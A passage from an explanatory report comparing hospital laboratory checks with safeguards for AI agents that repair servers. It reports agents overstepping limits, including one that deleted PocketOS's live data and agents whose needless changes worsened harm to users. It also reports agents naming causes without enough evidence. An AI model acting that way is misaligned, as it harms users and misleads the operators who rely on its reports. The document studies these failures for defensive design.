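The telemetry recorded real disturbances correctly. In the terms used for the GitHub and AWS outages, an agent that blamed a disturbance was misinterpreting a true reading. Checking the log again would only have confirmed that the unrelated program had restarted. The agent needed to consider whether the restart could explain the customers' failed requests, or wait two minutes to see whether the failures continued after the disturbance ended.

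### Settling on the first plausible cause

Clark and colleagues read the records of the agents' work and found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the program that serves the shop's web pages lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus and Claude Code did not inspect that program in any run. Stratus attributed the failure to another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code to the software that records traces.

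Raising the memory limit did not repair the fault. A low limit can be a permanent feature of an application, and like the routine "Allocation Failure" entries in the banking system's logs, it looks suspicious whether or not anything is wrong. An agent can therefore make this mistake even when nobody has injected noise.

In another problem, the benchmark set an invalid database password, and a program that needed the database kept crashing. The agents often blamed a memory shortage, even though they had seen that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the program's own connection failed. That combination fits a rejected password better than a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory. Unlike the doctor who missed the signs on the 54-year-old man's ECG, this agent had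 noticed the conflicting evidence.

A third agent proposed repairs to a network rule that did not exist. Requests to one service in the hotel application were taking about 300 milliseconds, although the service itself finished its work almost instantly. The real fault was a setting that made programs clear their memory far too often, but the agent concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. If it had looked up the machine's network rules before submitting its diagnosis, it would have seen that there was no such rule.

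Agents made these mistakes even though, on average, they ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands before first changing anything. But about 87% of those reads used just two commands, one that lists the state of the system's components and one that prints logs. Once an agent has settled on a cause, it can run twenty queries about it and learn little, as Jennifer Rufer's doctor did by repeating the same hCG test 44 times.

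An agent's choice of what to read can also rule out the right answer from the start. In one SREGym problem, a faulty disk returned errors when a database tried to read its files. Claude Code, Codex and Stratus each tried it three times without noise, and none of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22, which is two of the nine questions. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy use or poor error handling in the application, and never mentioned that the hardware might be defective.

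Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) name these habits in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. Their list of 16 reasoning failures includes anchoring bias, in which a model fixes on one explanation too early, and failure to update belief, in which it keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts. In 48,000 simulated runs, they compared six openly available models at finding a fault from a prepared set of alerts. The model investigated step by step in some runs, and in others it was given everything at once and asked for an immediate answer.

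Investigating step by step often worked no better than answering at once, and the smaller models did much worse. The tools in this experiment could only return a map of the system and alerts the researchers had already collected, so the extra steps gave the models no new measurements. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, cite a comparison from live operations in which agents did better than simpler assistants, mainly because they gathered more evidence. One new reading may therefore help much more than further reasoning about the existing ones.

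More data did not always help either. When Riddell and colleagues removed all the alerts based on traces, the share of fully correct diagnoses rose by six or seven percentage points in some cases. The models had focused on which programs called each other and neglected other connections, such as which programs shared a machine. These models were much weaker than the best current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but Clark and colleagues saw the same anchoring in newer models.

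One of Google's design principles could make anchoring easier to catch. It requires an agent to explain why it acted and which options it considered and rejected (Malesevic and Heiser, *AI in SRE*, the article rather than the longer white paper of the same name). In the password case, an engineer reviewing such an explanation could have asked why the agent dismissed the failed connection.

### Comparing agents with doing nothing

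*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of an application for much longer and gives them many problems at once. The benchmark introduces about sixty faults over an hour, then adds none for half an hour. On average, about six faults are active at a time, with peaks of ten or eleven. Every two minutes the agent receives the full history of alerts and has 110 seconds to investigate and act. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

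The researchers tested ten methods on three applications. Nine used a language model, and each ran on every application once with Kimi K2.5 and once with GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, used no AI and answered each kind of alert with a fixed response, such as a restart or a rollback. Methods earned credit for grouping alerts correctly, naming the cause and repairing the fault while it was still active. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

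Tian and colleagues also measured the harm to users. At each moment *t*, let *e*(*t*) be the share of requests that fail, *ℓ*(*t*) the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and *q*(*t*) the number of requests per second. Service degradation is then

*D* = ∫ min{1, *e*(*t*) + *ℓ*(*t*)} *q*(*t*) d*t*,

which is approximately the number of requests that failed or were slow. If an application receives 100 requests a second, and 5% fail and 15% are slow for ten minutes, then *D* is 0.20 × 100 × 600, or 12,000 requests. The researchers divided each method's *D* by the *D* from a run with the same faults in which no agent acted. If that run had 10,000 degraded requests, the result in this example would be 120%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

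This comparison serves the same purpose as an untreated group in a drug trial. Many faults end without a repair. In this benchmark the software removes them, and in real systems a surge of traffic passes or a program restarts. If a service recovers after an agent acts, the agent may not have caused the recovery. Restarts and rollbacks can also interrupt service for customers who had no problem before. *D* includes this damage, but a count of successful repairs does not.

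Across the 19 combinations of method and model, degradation ranged from 77.4% to 150.5% of the level with no action, and it was above 100% in seven. The table shows the combinations for which Tian and colleagues also report how many changes the method made.

| Method | Model | Changes made in three runs | Faults repaired | Degradation, with no action as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0% | 92.8% |
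| OpsMem | Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 0% | 124.3% |
| OpenSRE | Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 0% | 99.7% |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 46 | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 68 | 0% | 150.5% |
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 69 | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Runbook | None | 179 | 2.4% | 111.0% |

ORBIT never changed anything, so in a perfectly repeatable test its degradation would be 100% of the level with no action. It was 92.8% with Kimi K2.5 and 98.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna, so degradation can vary by at least seven percentage points for reasons unrelated to repairs. The variation may be much larger. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs, and its degradation was 24% above the level with no action, so either one of those changes did a lot of damage or chance produced most of the difference.

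The good results are also hard to attribute to repairs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpsMem reached 77.4% and Claude Code 80.7%, but neither had any verified repairs. They may have relieved some symptoms without removing a fault, or been lucky. With one run per application, the benchmark cannot reliably rank the methods by the harm they cause.

The choice of model may matter more. Degradation averaged 113% across the nine methods with Kimi K2.5 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and seven of the nine did better with Luna. RAG's degradation fell from 150.5% to 93.5%. An operator should therefore retest an agent before switching its model.

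The schedule was also severe. The median time to a successful repair was seven to thirteen minutes, depending on the method, and by then the benchmark had removed many of the faults. In shorter runs with only five faults, all of which stayed until the end, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of the faults. Those runs differed in other ways too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the lighter load.

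As the load grew, agents reported more without checking much more. During the run with Kimi K2.5, ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, went from about four reports per turn to 35. Its read-only queries rose only from about nine to 14, so queries per report fell from more than two to less than half. Some reports only assign an alert to an incident and need little checking, but a busy agent is also more likely to confuse one fault with another. In the three applications, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

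Tian and colleagues chose their two models partly for their low cost and note that neither was the most capable available. Stronger models than those in either benchmark now exist and may diagnose and repair more faults, but an operator would have to run the same tests to find out whether they also make fewer unnecessary changes.

### Tests on a healthy system

Every SREGym problem contains at least one fault, and SRE-Marathon injects faults in every run. An agent in either benchmark can therefore assume that something is wrong, which a repair agent in ordinary use cannot do because some of its alerts will be false. AIOpsLab, a benchmark from 2025, included a few tasks with no fault, but the models in its results are now old.

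The system is close to healthy at the end of an SRE-Marathon run. New faults stop after an hour and each lasts at most twelve minutes, so all injected faults are scheduled to end by minute 72. In the last ten minutes, most methods with Kimi K2.5 had nearly stopped trying to change the system, but RAG and Keep-agent still attempted at least one change per turn on average. Both received the full alert history at every turn, including alerts about faults that had ended, and may have been responding to those old alerts. Some of the late changes could also have been sensible attempts to undo damage from earlier repairs.

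Over their complete runs, 47% of RAG's changes and 46% of Keep-agent's matched no live fault. These figures probably overstate the share of pointless changes, because Tian and colleagues matched each change to the service where a fault began. A useful change to another service affected by the fault would therefore be counted as matching no fault.

Neither benchmark tests how an agent responds to false telemetry. Tian and colleagues deliberately left telemetry settings alone when they wrote faulty configuration changes. One SREGym problem disables part of the monitoring software, but it also breaks a service that customers use, so the agent still has something to repair. Neither group describes a problem like the AWS load balancer failure, in which the right response was to leave the machines in service.

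A test with false alerts would also have to include real faults, because otherwise ORBIT, which never changes anything, would get a perfect score. The test should report both how often the agent leaves a healthy system alone and how often it repairs a broken one. Even a low rate of mistakes can matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, with 144 false alerts and five real failures a day, an agent that acted on one false alert in ten would make about 14 needless repairs a day, or nearly three for every real failure.

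## Checking whose reading it is and whether it is fit to use

Before a doctor interprets a potassium of 6.8, the hospital should know whose blood is in the tube, whether the sample is in good condition and whether the result is plausible for that patient. A repair agent needs to know the same things about a server reading. Hospitals have written rules for these checks and counted some of the errors that get past them.

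### Identifying the patient

The Joint Commission (2024), which accredits American hospitals and laboratories, requires staff to use at least two identifiers when they collect blood, such as the patient's name and an assigned number, but not a room number. Staff must also label the tube in front of the patient. In *Association of Anaesthetists guidelines*, Shah, Klein and colleagues (2025) ask for a surname, forename, date of birth and unique number on both the sample and the request form for transfusions in the UK.

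One identifier is not enough because two patients may share it. Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy (2026), in *Near Miss*, describe two women with the same forename, surname and year of birth. A midwife registered one of them, who was pregnant and new to the hospital, under the other's hospital number. The identity check then showed that the date of birth did not match, but the midwife assumed this was a clerical error and changed the record to make it match. The laboratory discovered the mistake when the pregnant woman's blood group differed from the earlier one on file.

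Rosa and colleagues count 992 UK reports of "wrong blood in tube" in 2025, the highest number in any year. The term means that the blood did not come from the person named on the label. In 394 cases the main cause was failing to identify the patient correctly, and in 335 it was labelling the tube away from the patient. In one case, staff drew blood from the wrong patient because the request form gave the wrong bed number.

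Reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they do not include the number of correct samples. *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors* (Dunbar and Kaufman, 2022) cites estimates of 4.3 to 5.8 errors per 10,000 samples. A comparison of hospitals that had tested over two million transfusion samples found one error per 3,046 samples where staff identified patients by eye, and one per 14,606 where they used electronic systems such as wristband scanners. These rates allow for errors that testing cannot reveal because both patients have the same blood group. The hospitals with electronic systems may also have been more careful in other ways, so the systems may not explain the whole difference.

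Strict labelling rules can delay treatment. *Audit of Group and Save Sample Rejection in Fractured Neck of Femur* notes that when a laboratory rejects a blood-group sample from a patient with a broken hip, staff have to draw blood again, which may delay surgery. But small labelling faults are a strong warning that the sample may be from the wrong patient. When 18 laboratories tested 2,844 tubes they had rejected for such faults, they estimated that one in 28 held the wrong patient's blood, about a hundred times the rate at the hospitals that identified patients by eye.

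### Confirming a blood group on a second sample

*Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites observations that staff did not follow patient identification guidelines in up to 16% of blood collections. A blood group error can kill the patient, so hospitals require a second test of the patient's group before they give blood of a specific group.

Carter BloodCare's *32nd Edition AABB Standards* (2020) quotes the rule of AABB, an American body that sets standards for blood banks, which requires "two determinations of the recipient's ABO group", the first on a current sample. AABB (2026) has since issued a 35th edition, and the changes it highlighted do not concern this rule. Newitt's *Transfusion medicine* (2026) describes a similar rule from the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories. In the UK, *Guidelines for pre-transfusion compatibility procedures in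 blood transfusion laboratories* (Milkins, Berryman and colleagues, 2012) recommends a second sample for any patient whose group is not already on file, unless the hospital has secure electronic identification.

The rules differ mainly in when a laboratory may test the same tube twice:

| Rule | Earlier result on file | New sample | Same tube again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB, quoted by Carter BloodCare | Accepted | Accepted if staff collect it at a different time and identify the patient again | Accepted only with validated electronic identification |
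| College of American Pathologists, described by Newitt | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, but with a restriction when a computer selects the blood |
| UK, from Milkins and colleagues | Accepted | Recommended for new patients | In urgent cases only, preferably by a different method |

The American restriction applies when a computer matches donor and patient from their recorded groups and the blood is not group O. Retesting the same tube is then acceptable only if staff used something like a bedside scanner to collect it. When the laboratory mixes donor cells with the patient's sample to see whether they react, the rule allows a retest of the same tube. That retest can catch a testing mistake but not a tube that holds another person's blood, because the donor blood will match whoever the sample came from.

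A second sample is useful only if staff collect it separately. If one tube in 3,046 holds the wrong blood and the two collections are independent, both tubes will be wrong about once in nine million pairs. If a nurse fills both tubes at once and saves one to send later, both will be wrong once in 3,046 pairs, and the two results will agree. Milkins and colleagues warn about this practice, and Dunbar and Kaufman found it in two of the 260 errors whose causes they could classify. Even separate collections can share a fault, such as a wristband with another patient's details.

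An earlier result can replace the second sample if the hospital can be sure it belongs to the same patient. Shah and colleagues add that a computer may select the blood only if the earlier result carries the same patient identification and reached the laboratory electronically, with no manual step.

Dunbar and Kaufman collected 331 cases of wrong blood in tube from 36 centres in 11 countries. Testing exposed 191 of them before transfusion, 152 through comparison with an earlier blood group and 38 through a second sample. The second sample probably caught fewer because hospitals mostly require it for patients with no earlier result, so the figures do not show that it is the weaker check. In the UK reports, the wrong blood was in the earlier sample in 58 cases, often discovered because of the second-sample rule, so a conflict between two results does not show which one is wrong.

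Dunbar and Kaufman also cite a Canadian study in which hospitals that required a second sample had 0.4 errors per 10,000 samples, compared with 1 at other hospitals. This is weak evidence for the rule because a second sample should expose more errors. The lower rate may mean that those hospitals were already more careful.

The UK rule applies only "where this does not impede the delivery of urgent red cells". In an emergency, the hospital can give group O red cells, whose ABO group is safe for almost any patient, until it has tested a second sample. Milkins and colleagues also see an argument for skipping the second sample if the first shows group O, since the patient will receive group O red cells whether or not the result is right. They add a caution about plasma, because group O plasma can harm patients of other groups.

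### Identifying the machine

Before changing anything, a repair agent should confirm which machine or database it is working on and which environment it is in, the live system or a test copy. It can check both identifiers in less than a second. A network address, like a hospital bed number, is a poor identifier because it can be reassigned. A better choice is the permanent identifier that a cloud provider gives each resource, together with an environment name that the agent gets from the resource itself.

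If the identifiers disagree, the agent should stop. The midwife treated a mismatch as a clerical error to correct, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's live data was also trying to correct a mismatch. The rejected blood tubes suggest that even a small discrepancy is worth investigating.

The most common contributing factor in Dunbar and Kaufman's cases was that another patient's labels or tubes were within reach during collection (61% of cases with enough detail). The equivalent for an agent is having a password or access token for a system it isn't working on. Removing these credentials before the agent starts is safer than relying on it to choose the right one.

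The machine version of the check is weaker in several ways. A patient who is awake can give a name and date of birth without looking at the wristband, but a server's name and address may both come from one inventory file, where a single wrong entry would make both wrong. An engineer who creates a live system by copying a test system's settings may also copy the label "test". At Replit, where development and live versions shared one database, an agent could have identified the database correctly without detecting that live data was at risk.

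Machines also change faster than patients. Cloud software may replace a failed program with a new copy within seconds, and the copy may have a different identifier. So an agent that confirmed its target ten minutes ago has to confirm it again immediately before the repair.

### Measuring hemolysis

After confirming whose sample it has, the laboratory needs to check whether the sample is fit to measure. To detect hemolysis, an analyser shines light of several wavelengths through the fluid, estimates the amount of hemoglobin from the light absorbed, and reports it as the hemolysis index. Manufacturers use different scales, so a limit that suits one analyser may be wrong for another.

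A rough calculation shows how a laboratory can turn the index into a limit for potassium. Red cells contain about 330 grams of hemoglobin and 100 mmol of potassium per litre. Each gram of escaped hemoglobin therefore comes with about 100/330, or 0.3 mmol, of potassium. If *h* is the escaped hemoglobin in grams per litre of fluid, then

potassium error ≈ 0.3 × *h* mmol/L.

A laboratory that wanted a warning once the error reached 0.3 mmol/L would set the warning limit at 1 g/L. If it considered an error of 1 mmol/L too large to report, it would withhold results from samples above about 3.3 g/L. The real ratio varies from sample to sample, so the formula is good enough for setting limits but not for correcting a patient's result.

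Limits also have to differ between tests. Hemolysis changes sodium very little, so one tube can give a usable sodium result and an unusable potassium result. Laboratories have not agreed on standard limits.

When a bedside analyser cannot measure hemolysis, other results from the same sample can help identify falsely high potassium readings. Researchers trained a statistical model to do this using data from 3,489 patient visits. The model uses patterns such as the raised creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys, that often accompanies a true high potassium. In a later test on 496 sets of results, its published accuracy implies that it identified 14 of 17 falsely high readings and wrongly flagged two others. The data came from one hospital, and nobody confirmed the cause of each false reading.

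### Withholding a result or adding a warning

Laboratories disagree about whether to withhold a potassium result from a hemolyzed sample or report it with a warning. The death of the man treated for a reading of 5.9 supports withholding, because his doctor saw the number but missed the note. The argument for reporting comes from the patient whose potassium rose from 7.4 to 8.4 while doctors waited for a new sample. If the laboratory had withheld the 7.4, they might not have known he could be in danger.

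Hemolysis adds potassium, so unless something else is wrong with the sample, the true level is no higher than the reading. A hemolyzed sample that reads 3.3 therefore comes from a patient with low potassium, and the laboratory should report it urgently. If a hemolyzed sample reads 6.8, the true level could be almost anything below that. For high readings, the laboratory could withhold the number but phone the doctor to say that potassium may be high, and ask for a new sample and an ECG. This keeps a misleading number out of the record without hiding the possible danger, but it takes staff time.

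Rejecting hemolyzed samples can also be a mistake when red cells are bursting inside the patient, as happens in some diseases and after a mismatched transfusion. Every new sample will then be hemolyzed too, and the high potassium may be real. A laboratory that keeps asking for better samples delays the diagnosis.

### Checking that telemetry is fresh and complete

Telemetry has no standard quality measure as widely used as the hemolysis index, so operators have to define their own. An agent can check how old the newest reading is, how many of the expected machines are reporting, and whether the monitoring software is working.

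As with hemolysis, incomplete data can still set limits on the true value. Suppose 100 servers handle equal numbers of requests, 60 report a 1% error rate, and the other 40 report nothing. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if those 40 are working perfectly, to 40.6%, if all their requests are failing. An agent that averages the available readings will get 1% and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

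Computers have an advantage over laboratories here because they usually record the time of every reading. Plebani and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 70% of laboratories did not know exactly when staff had collected the samples they received. But even a recent reading may be out of date by the time the agent acts, as the AWS outage showed.

Missing telemetry is also harder to interpret than a spoiled blood sample. A clotted or leaking tube usually reveals little about the patient's potassium, but a server may stop reporting because the monitoring connection failed or the server itself failed. An agent that discards incomplete data may therefore discard the best evidence of the fault. It should investigate the gap, for example by trying to reach the server directly.

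### Whether the telemetry is enough for a diagnosis

Telemetry can be fresh and complete but still lack what a diagnosis requires. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) studied this using records of AI agents' work rather than server telemetry. In each run, a series of components had to update one specific item, such as a customer's order. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong item. The later steps updated that item without an error message, and only a final check found the mismatch. The fault resembles a correctly labelled tube that contains someone else's blood, since everything looks normal until someone compares the result with the expected one.

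Five language models had to decide whether each run had failed and, if so, which step had introduced the fault. When the models could see the full record, all five detected nearly every failure, but the share of faulty runs in which they identified the right step ranged from 33.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5).

Zhu and Pu then removed everything except the basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard. The models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the right step more than 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they picked the step where the symptom appeared. The test used only one selection of fields, and a company that uses OpenTelemetry can record more.

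The most important detail was the reference that the faulty component had chosen. No model ever found the right step without it, partly because the benchmark's faulty runs came in pairs that looked identical once that detail was hidden. Even a perfect method could not have averaged above 50% under that condition. Information about which component did what also mattered. In a reduced version of the record, the models found the right step in 86.1–100% of cases with that information and in 5.6–61.8% without it.

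The researchers also tested whether models would admit that the evidence was insufficient. They used pairs of identical records with different causes and told the models not to name a cause unless the evidence supported only one. When the records contained little detail, no model named a cause. When they contained a lot, most models often did:

| Model | Named a cause without enough evidence | After an instruction to rule out other causes first |
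|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The instruction also made some models too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34.0% of the answerable questions, up from 24.3%.

These faults were artificial and mostly of one kind. On 218 records of real failures by AI agents, the same models found the decisive step in only 9.6–24.3% of cases, even with the full record. Server telemetry may give different results, but the experiment suggests that an agent should not assume it has enough data just because it has a lot. A rule could instead list the readings that each repair depends on. Before a rollback, for instance, the agent would need evidence linking the fault to a particular release. A restart needs less, because it can restore service even when the cause is unknown.

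### Comparing a result with the previous one

A delta check compares a patient's result with the same patient's previous result and flags a large difference. One way to set the limit is the reference change value, which estimates how far apart two results from a stable patient can be by chance. If *a* is the variation of the measurement and *b* is the natural variation within a person, both in per cent, then the limit is

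*R* = 1.96 × √2 × √(*a*² + *b*²).

For potassium, 1.5% and 4.5% are reasonable values, which makes *R* about 13%. A patient whose last result was 4.2 mmol/L would get a flag if the next one differed by more than about 0.55 mmol/L. The 1.96 means that 5% of stable patients will exceed the limit by chance.

That 5% is much larger than the share of samples with the wrong patient's blood. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* estimates that share at about one in 1,000, which is probably too low because many errors go unreported. At that rate, ten of every 10,000 samples would contain the wrong blood. If the delta check caught six of them and also flagged 500 correct samples, about 1% of its flags would be for real mix-ups. Hospital patients are often far from stable, which adds false flags. A laboratory can widen the limit to reduce them,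 but it will then miss more mix-ups.

Comparing blood groups works much better because a person's blood group almost never changes. A disagreement nearly always means an error, whereas a jump in potassium may mean the patient has become ill. Even so, about four in ten random pairs of people in the UK share an ABO group, so many mix-ups produce no disagreement.

Machine-learning detectors improve on the delta check by comparing many results at once. Researchers trained one on 135,128 blood counts, half of which they had altered to imitate mix-ups. In a test on similar data, it caught 96.8% of the mix-ups and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the correct samples. Since half the samples were mix-ups, more than 99% of its flags would have been right. The researchers then ran it on 38,187 routine blood counts over 22 weeks. It found 12 real cases of wrong blood in tube, including some that the laboratory's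 usual procedures had missed, but only 10.9% of its flags were right because mix-ups are much rarer in routine samples than in the test data.

At 10.9%, the laboratory would investigate about nine samples for each serious error it found. That is probably worth the effort, since the detector would raise only about 110 flags in 22 weeks, or five a week. However, it needs a blood count from the previous six days and does not cover patients who receive transfusions. Random swaps may also be easier to detect than real ones, such as the 48 mix-ups between a mother's blood and umbilical cord blood, and the five involving twins, that Rosa and colleagues list.

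### Comparing a machine with its normal state

Software can compare a server's memory use with its normal level in the same way. Engineers usually treat a large difference as a possible fault in the server, whereas laboratory staff treat a sudden change as a reason to doubt the sample. An agent should consider both a server fault and a bad reading, because a reading that drops from 50% to 0% in a second may come from a broken monitor.

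The normal level is also less stable. A new release can change a program's normal memory use overnight, so last week's readings may be the wrong comparison. The agent can compare readings from the same version at the same time of day, over a period long enough to include routine cycles such as the garbage collection that misled the banking system's monitor. It can also compare the server with others running the same program, but this won't help if they all have the fault.

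An agent would do better to look for mislabelled telemetry by comparing things that rarely change, as a blood bank does. If readings filed under a database server come from a machine with a different permanent identifier or amount of installed memory, the label is probably wrong. Only a unique identifier can distinguish identical copies of a program.

### Releasing results without human review

Large laboratories produce too many results for staff to examine each one. Autoverification software releases a result if it passes a set of checks and sends the rest to a technologist. The software typically checks that the analyser passed its controls, the hemolysis index is below the limit, and the result lies within a set range and passes the delta check. It can also hold combinations that suggest an error, such as the high potassium and low calcium that EDTA causes.

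Human review catches mistakes, but it does not improve every check. Laboratories discovered 475 of the 992 UK cases of wrong blood in tube while authorising results. In one experiment with simulated mix-ups, however, a neural network performed worse when people could intervene in its decisions. Milkins and colleagues want the laboratory's computer to decide which patients qualify for computer-matched blood, without relying on "manual intervention or decision making". They also recommend limiting who can edit test results. For a repair agent, this suggests that a separate gateway should enforce the checks and that the agent should not be able to edit the records those checks use.

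Autoverification generally releases ordinary results and holds unusual ones for a person to review. An L4 repair agent, by contrast, does nothing about ordinary readings and acts alone on alarming ones. Laboratory experience with autoverification is therefore poor evidence that such an agent is safe, even if it uses the same checks.

If the software checks only the number, automatic release can also let through falsely normal results, such as a potassium of 3.5 from a hemolyzed sample. Likewise, when an error count drops to zero, an agent needs to check that the program counting the errors is still running before it closes the incident.

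## Choosing a repeat that can expose the error

When an alarming result passes the checks on identity and sample quality but still seems doubtful, laboratories usually repeat the test. The repeat can use the same specimen, a new sample from the patient, or a different method of measuring the same thing, such as testing whole blood instead of the separated fluid. Each kind of repeat exposes some errors and reproduces others.

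| Suspected error | Rerun | New sample, same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief analyser fault | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Wrong calibration or bad reagent | Exposes it only on another analyser | Exposes it only on another analyser | Usually exposes it |
| Hemolysis during collection | Reproduces it | Exposes it if the second collection goes better | Reproduces it if the specimen is the same |
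| Fragile white cells | Reproduces it | Reproduces it if staff handle the tube in the same way | Exposes it if the method leaves the cells intact |
| The patient's own antibodies | Reproduces it | Reproduces it | Usually exposes it |
| Wrong patient's blood | Reproduces it | Exposes it if staff identify the patient again | Reproduces it if the specimen is the same |

A repeat counts as independent confirmation only if the error suspected in the first reading could not also have caused the second. If a hemolyzed specimen gives a potassium reading of 6.8 and a rerun of the same specimen gives 6.8 again, the second result adds no information about the patient, though a doctor may well find it convincing.

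### What reruns find

Many laboratories rerun every critical value before they phone the doctor, a habit from the 1970s, when analysers were much less precise. *Utility of repeat testing of critical values* (Lehman, Howanitz and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 86 laboratories, most of them American. *Critical value repeats* (Paxton, 2010), an early account of the survey, reports that 60.8% always repeated critical chemistry results. *Critical lab results* (2014) reports that only 0.3% of repeat glucose results differed significantly from the first, and that over 99% of critical results were still critical the second time.

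Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012), in *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*, examined 25,553 repeated results from 30 common chemistry tests. They counted a first result as an error if it differed from the verified result by more than American laboratory standards allow. By this measure, 668 first results (2.6%) were errors. Only 102 of these errors, or 0.4% of all the repeats, were within the analyser's measuring range, the span of values it can measure reliably.

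Niu, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, found a similar pattern at a hospital in Jinan, China. They repeated 601 critical results for potassium, sodium, calcium and glucose. The repeat differed from the first result by more than the allowed limit for 12 of the 572 results within the measuring range (2.1%) and 12 of the 29 outside it (41.4%).

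Eleven of the 12 results behind the 41.4% were glucose readings above 33.3 mmol/L, the highest level the analyser could measure reliably. The laboratory diluted these samples before measuring them again, so the repeat was not a plain rerun. Every repeat gave a higher result than the first measurement, by 15% to 36%. The patients' glucose was dangerously high on both readings, so the 41.4% is not a false-alarm rate. For these patients, the repeat only improved the estimate of how high their glucose was.

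Niu and colleagues list both readings for all 24 pairs that differed by more than the limit. In five of these pairs, the second reading was no longer critical but was still clearly abnormal. One potassium reading, for example, went from 6.98 to 6.44. The other 577 pairs were within the limit, and their readings were too close for a critical result to have become normal. So none of the 601 repeats changed a critical result to a normal one.

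In Basel, by contrast, 35% of the high potassium results that doctors repeated on the same day were normal the second time. The Basel patients had milder results, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the main reason for the difference is probably that most false potassium results arise before the tube reaches the analyser. A rerun of the same tube can show that the analyser is precise, but it will give the same false result.

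Rates of disagreement also depend on how strictly researchers define it. Soleimani, Azadi and colleagues (2021), in *Termination of Repeat Testing in Chemical Laboratories Based on Practice Guidelines*, found that about a quarter of 7,714 reruns at an Iranian transplant hospital differed from the original result by more than the allowed limit. Their limit for calcium was 0.82%. In Jinan, the average pair of critical calcium readings differed by 3.0%, so a typical pair there would have exceeded the Iranian limit. The Iranian study excluded hemolyzed specimens because they needed a new sample.

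Reruns expose some errors. In the survey that Paxton describes, a few platelet counts rose as much as tenfold on the repeat, mostly at two laboratories. The researchers suspect that staff had not mixed the tubes properly, and that the platelets had spread more evenly by the second measurement. A rerun on a second analyser could also expose a wrong calibration or an expired reagent. Although 91.1% of the laboratories had a backup analyser, 79.2% repeated chemistry tests on the one that had produced the first result.

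When the two readings disagree, laboratories tend to trust the second. If it differed significantly from the first and was no longer critical, 86.1% of laboratories did not report a critical value. That is reasonable if the first measurement was faulty, but you cannot tell from two readings alone which one is wrong. Only 22.1% of chemistry laboratories had a written definition of a significant difference.

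Reruns also delay the phone call. Deetz and colleagues found median delays ranging from 5 minutes for blood gases to 17 minutes for glucose. In the slowest tenth of the laboratories that Lehman and colleagues surveyed, the median delay was at least 17 to 21 minutes, depending on the test.

### What new samples find

Repeating a bedside glucose test gives very different results from rerunning a laboratory test. A nurse tests a drop of blood from the patient's finger in a handheld meter and usually takes another drop for the repeat, so the repeat uses a new sample. *When Less Is Better* (Geaghan, 2015) argues against routine repeats but makes an exception for this test because of a study of readings above 33.3 or below 2.2 mmol/L. Staff repeated about 80% of them within ten minutes, and only 54.9% of the repeats agreed with the first reading. Agreement meant a difference of no more than 20%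 for high readings or about 0.8 mmol/L for low ones.

The researchers suspected that the way staff collected the blood caused some of the disagreement. Sugar on the patient's finger, for instance, can make the first drop read far too high. Some of the disagreement may also reflect a real change in glucose, since a patient whose first reading is very low may get sugar before the second test.

Repeats agreed more often when staff used the same meter or when the same person did both tests. Geaghan describes this as higher accuracy, but some of the agreement may come from repeated errors. A faulty meter, or a nurse who does not clean the patient's finger, can produce the same wrong reading twice. Repeats on the same meter may also agree more often because two meters always differ slightly, even when both work properly. The figures cannot separate these explanations, so an operator should not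 assume that the repeat that agrees most often is the best choice.

Paxton (2013) reports a less alarming figure from a survey of 50 laboratories. In the median laboratory, 81.7% of repeated bedside readings confirmed the first, and the share ranged from about half in the worst laboratories to all in the best. Although 92% of the laboratories had a policy of repeating critical bedside readings, the median laboratory repeated only 56% of them within ten minutes.

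New samples can be even more informative for potassium. In *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department*, Wilson, Adelman and colleagues (2020) selected 66 patients whose hemolyzed samples had shown high potassium but who were at low risk of really having it. All were adults under 65 with working kidneys and no blood cancer, and none took drugs that raise potassium. The median reading was 5.8 mmol/L in the hemolyzed samples and 3.9 in the new ones, and all 66 patients had normal potassium.

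Wilson and colleagues suggest that doctors could safely skip the new sample in such patients. But the study had only 66 patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs up to 6%, or about one patient in 17. The first reading had almost no correlation with the true level. The median gap between the two collections was also long, at 145 minutes.

A new sample can have the same error as the first. If blood is hard to draw from a patient's veins, the second collection may burst cells too, and a pneumatic tube system that damages fragile cells can damage them again. The rules for a second blood-group sample address a similar problem by requiring staff to identify the patient again.

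### When only a different method works

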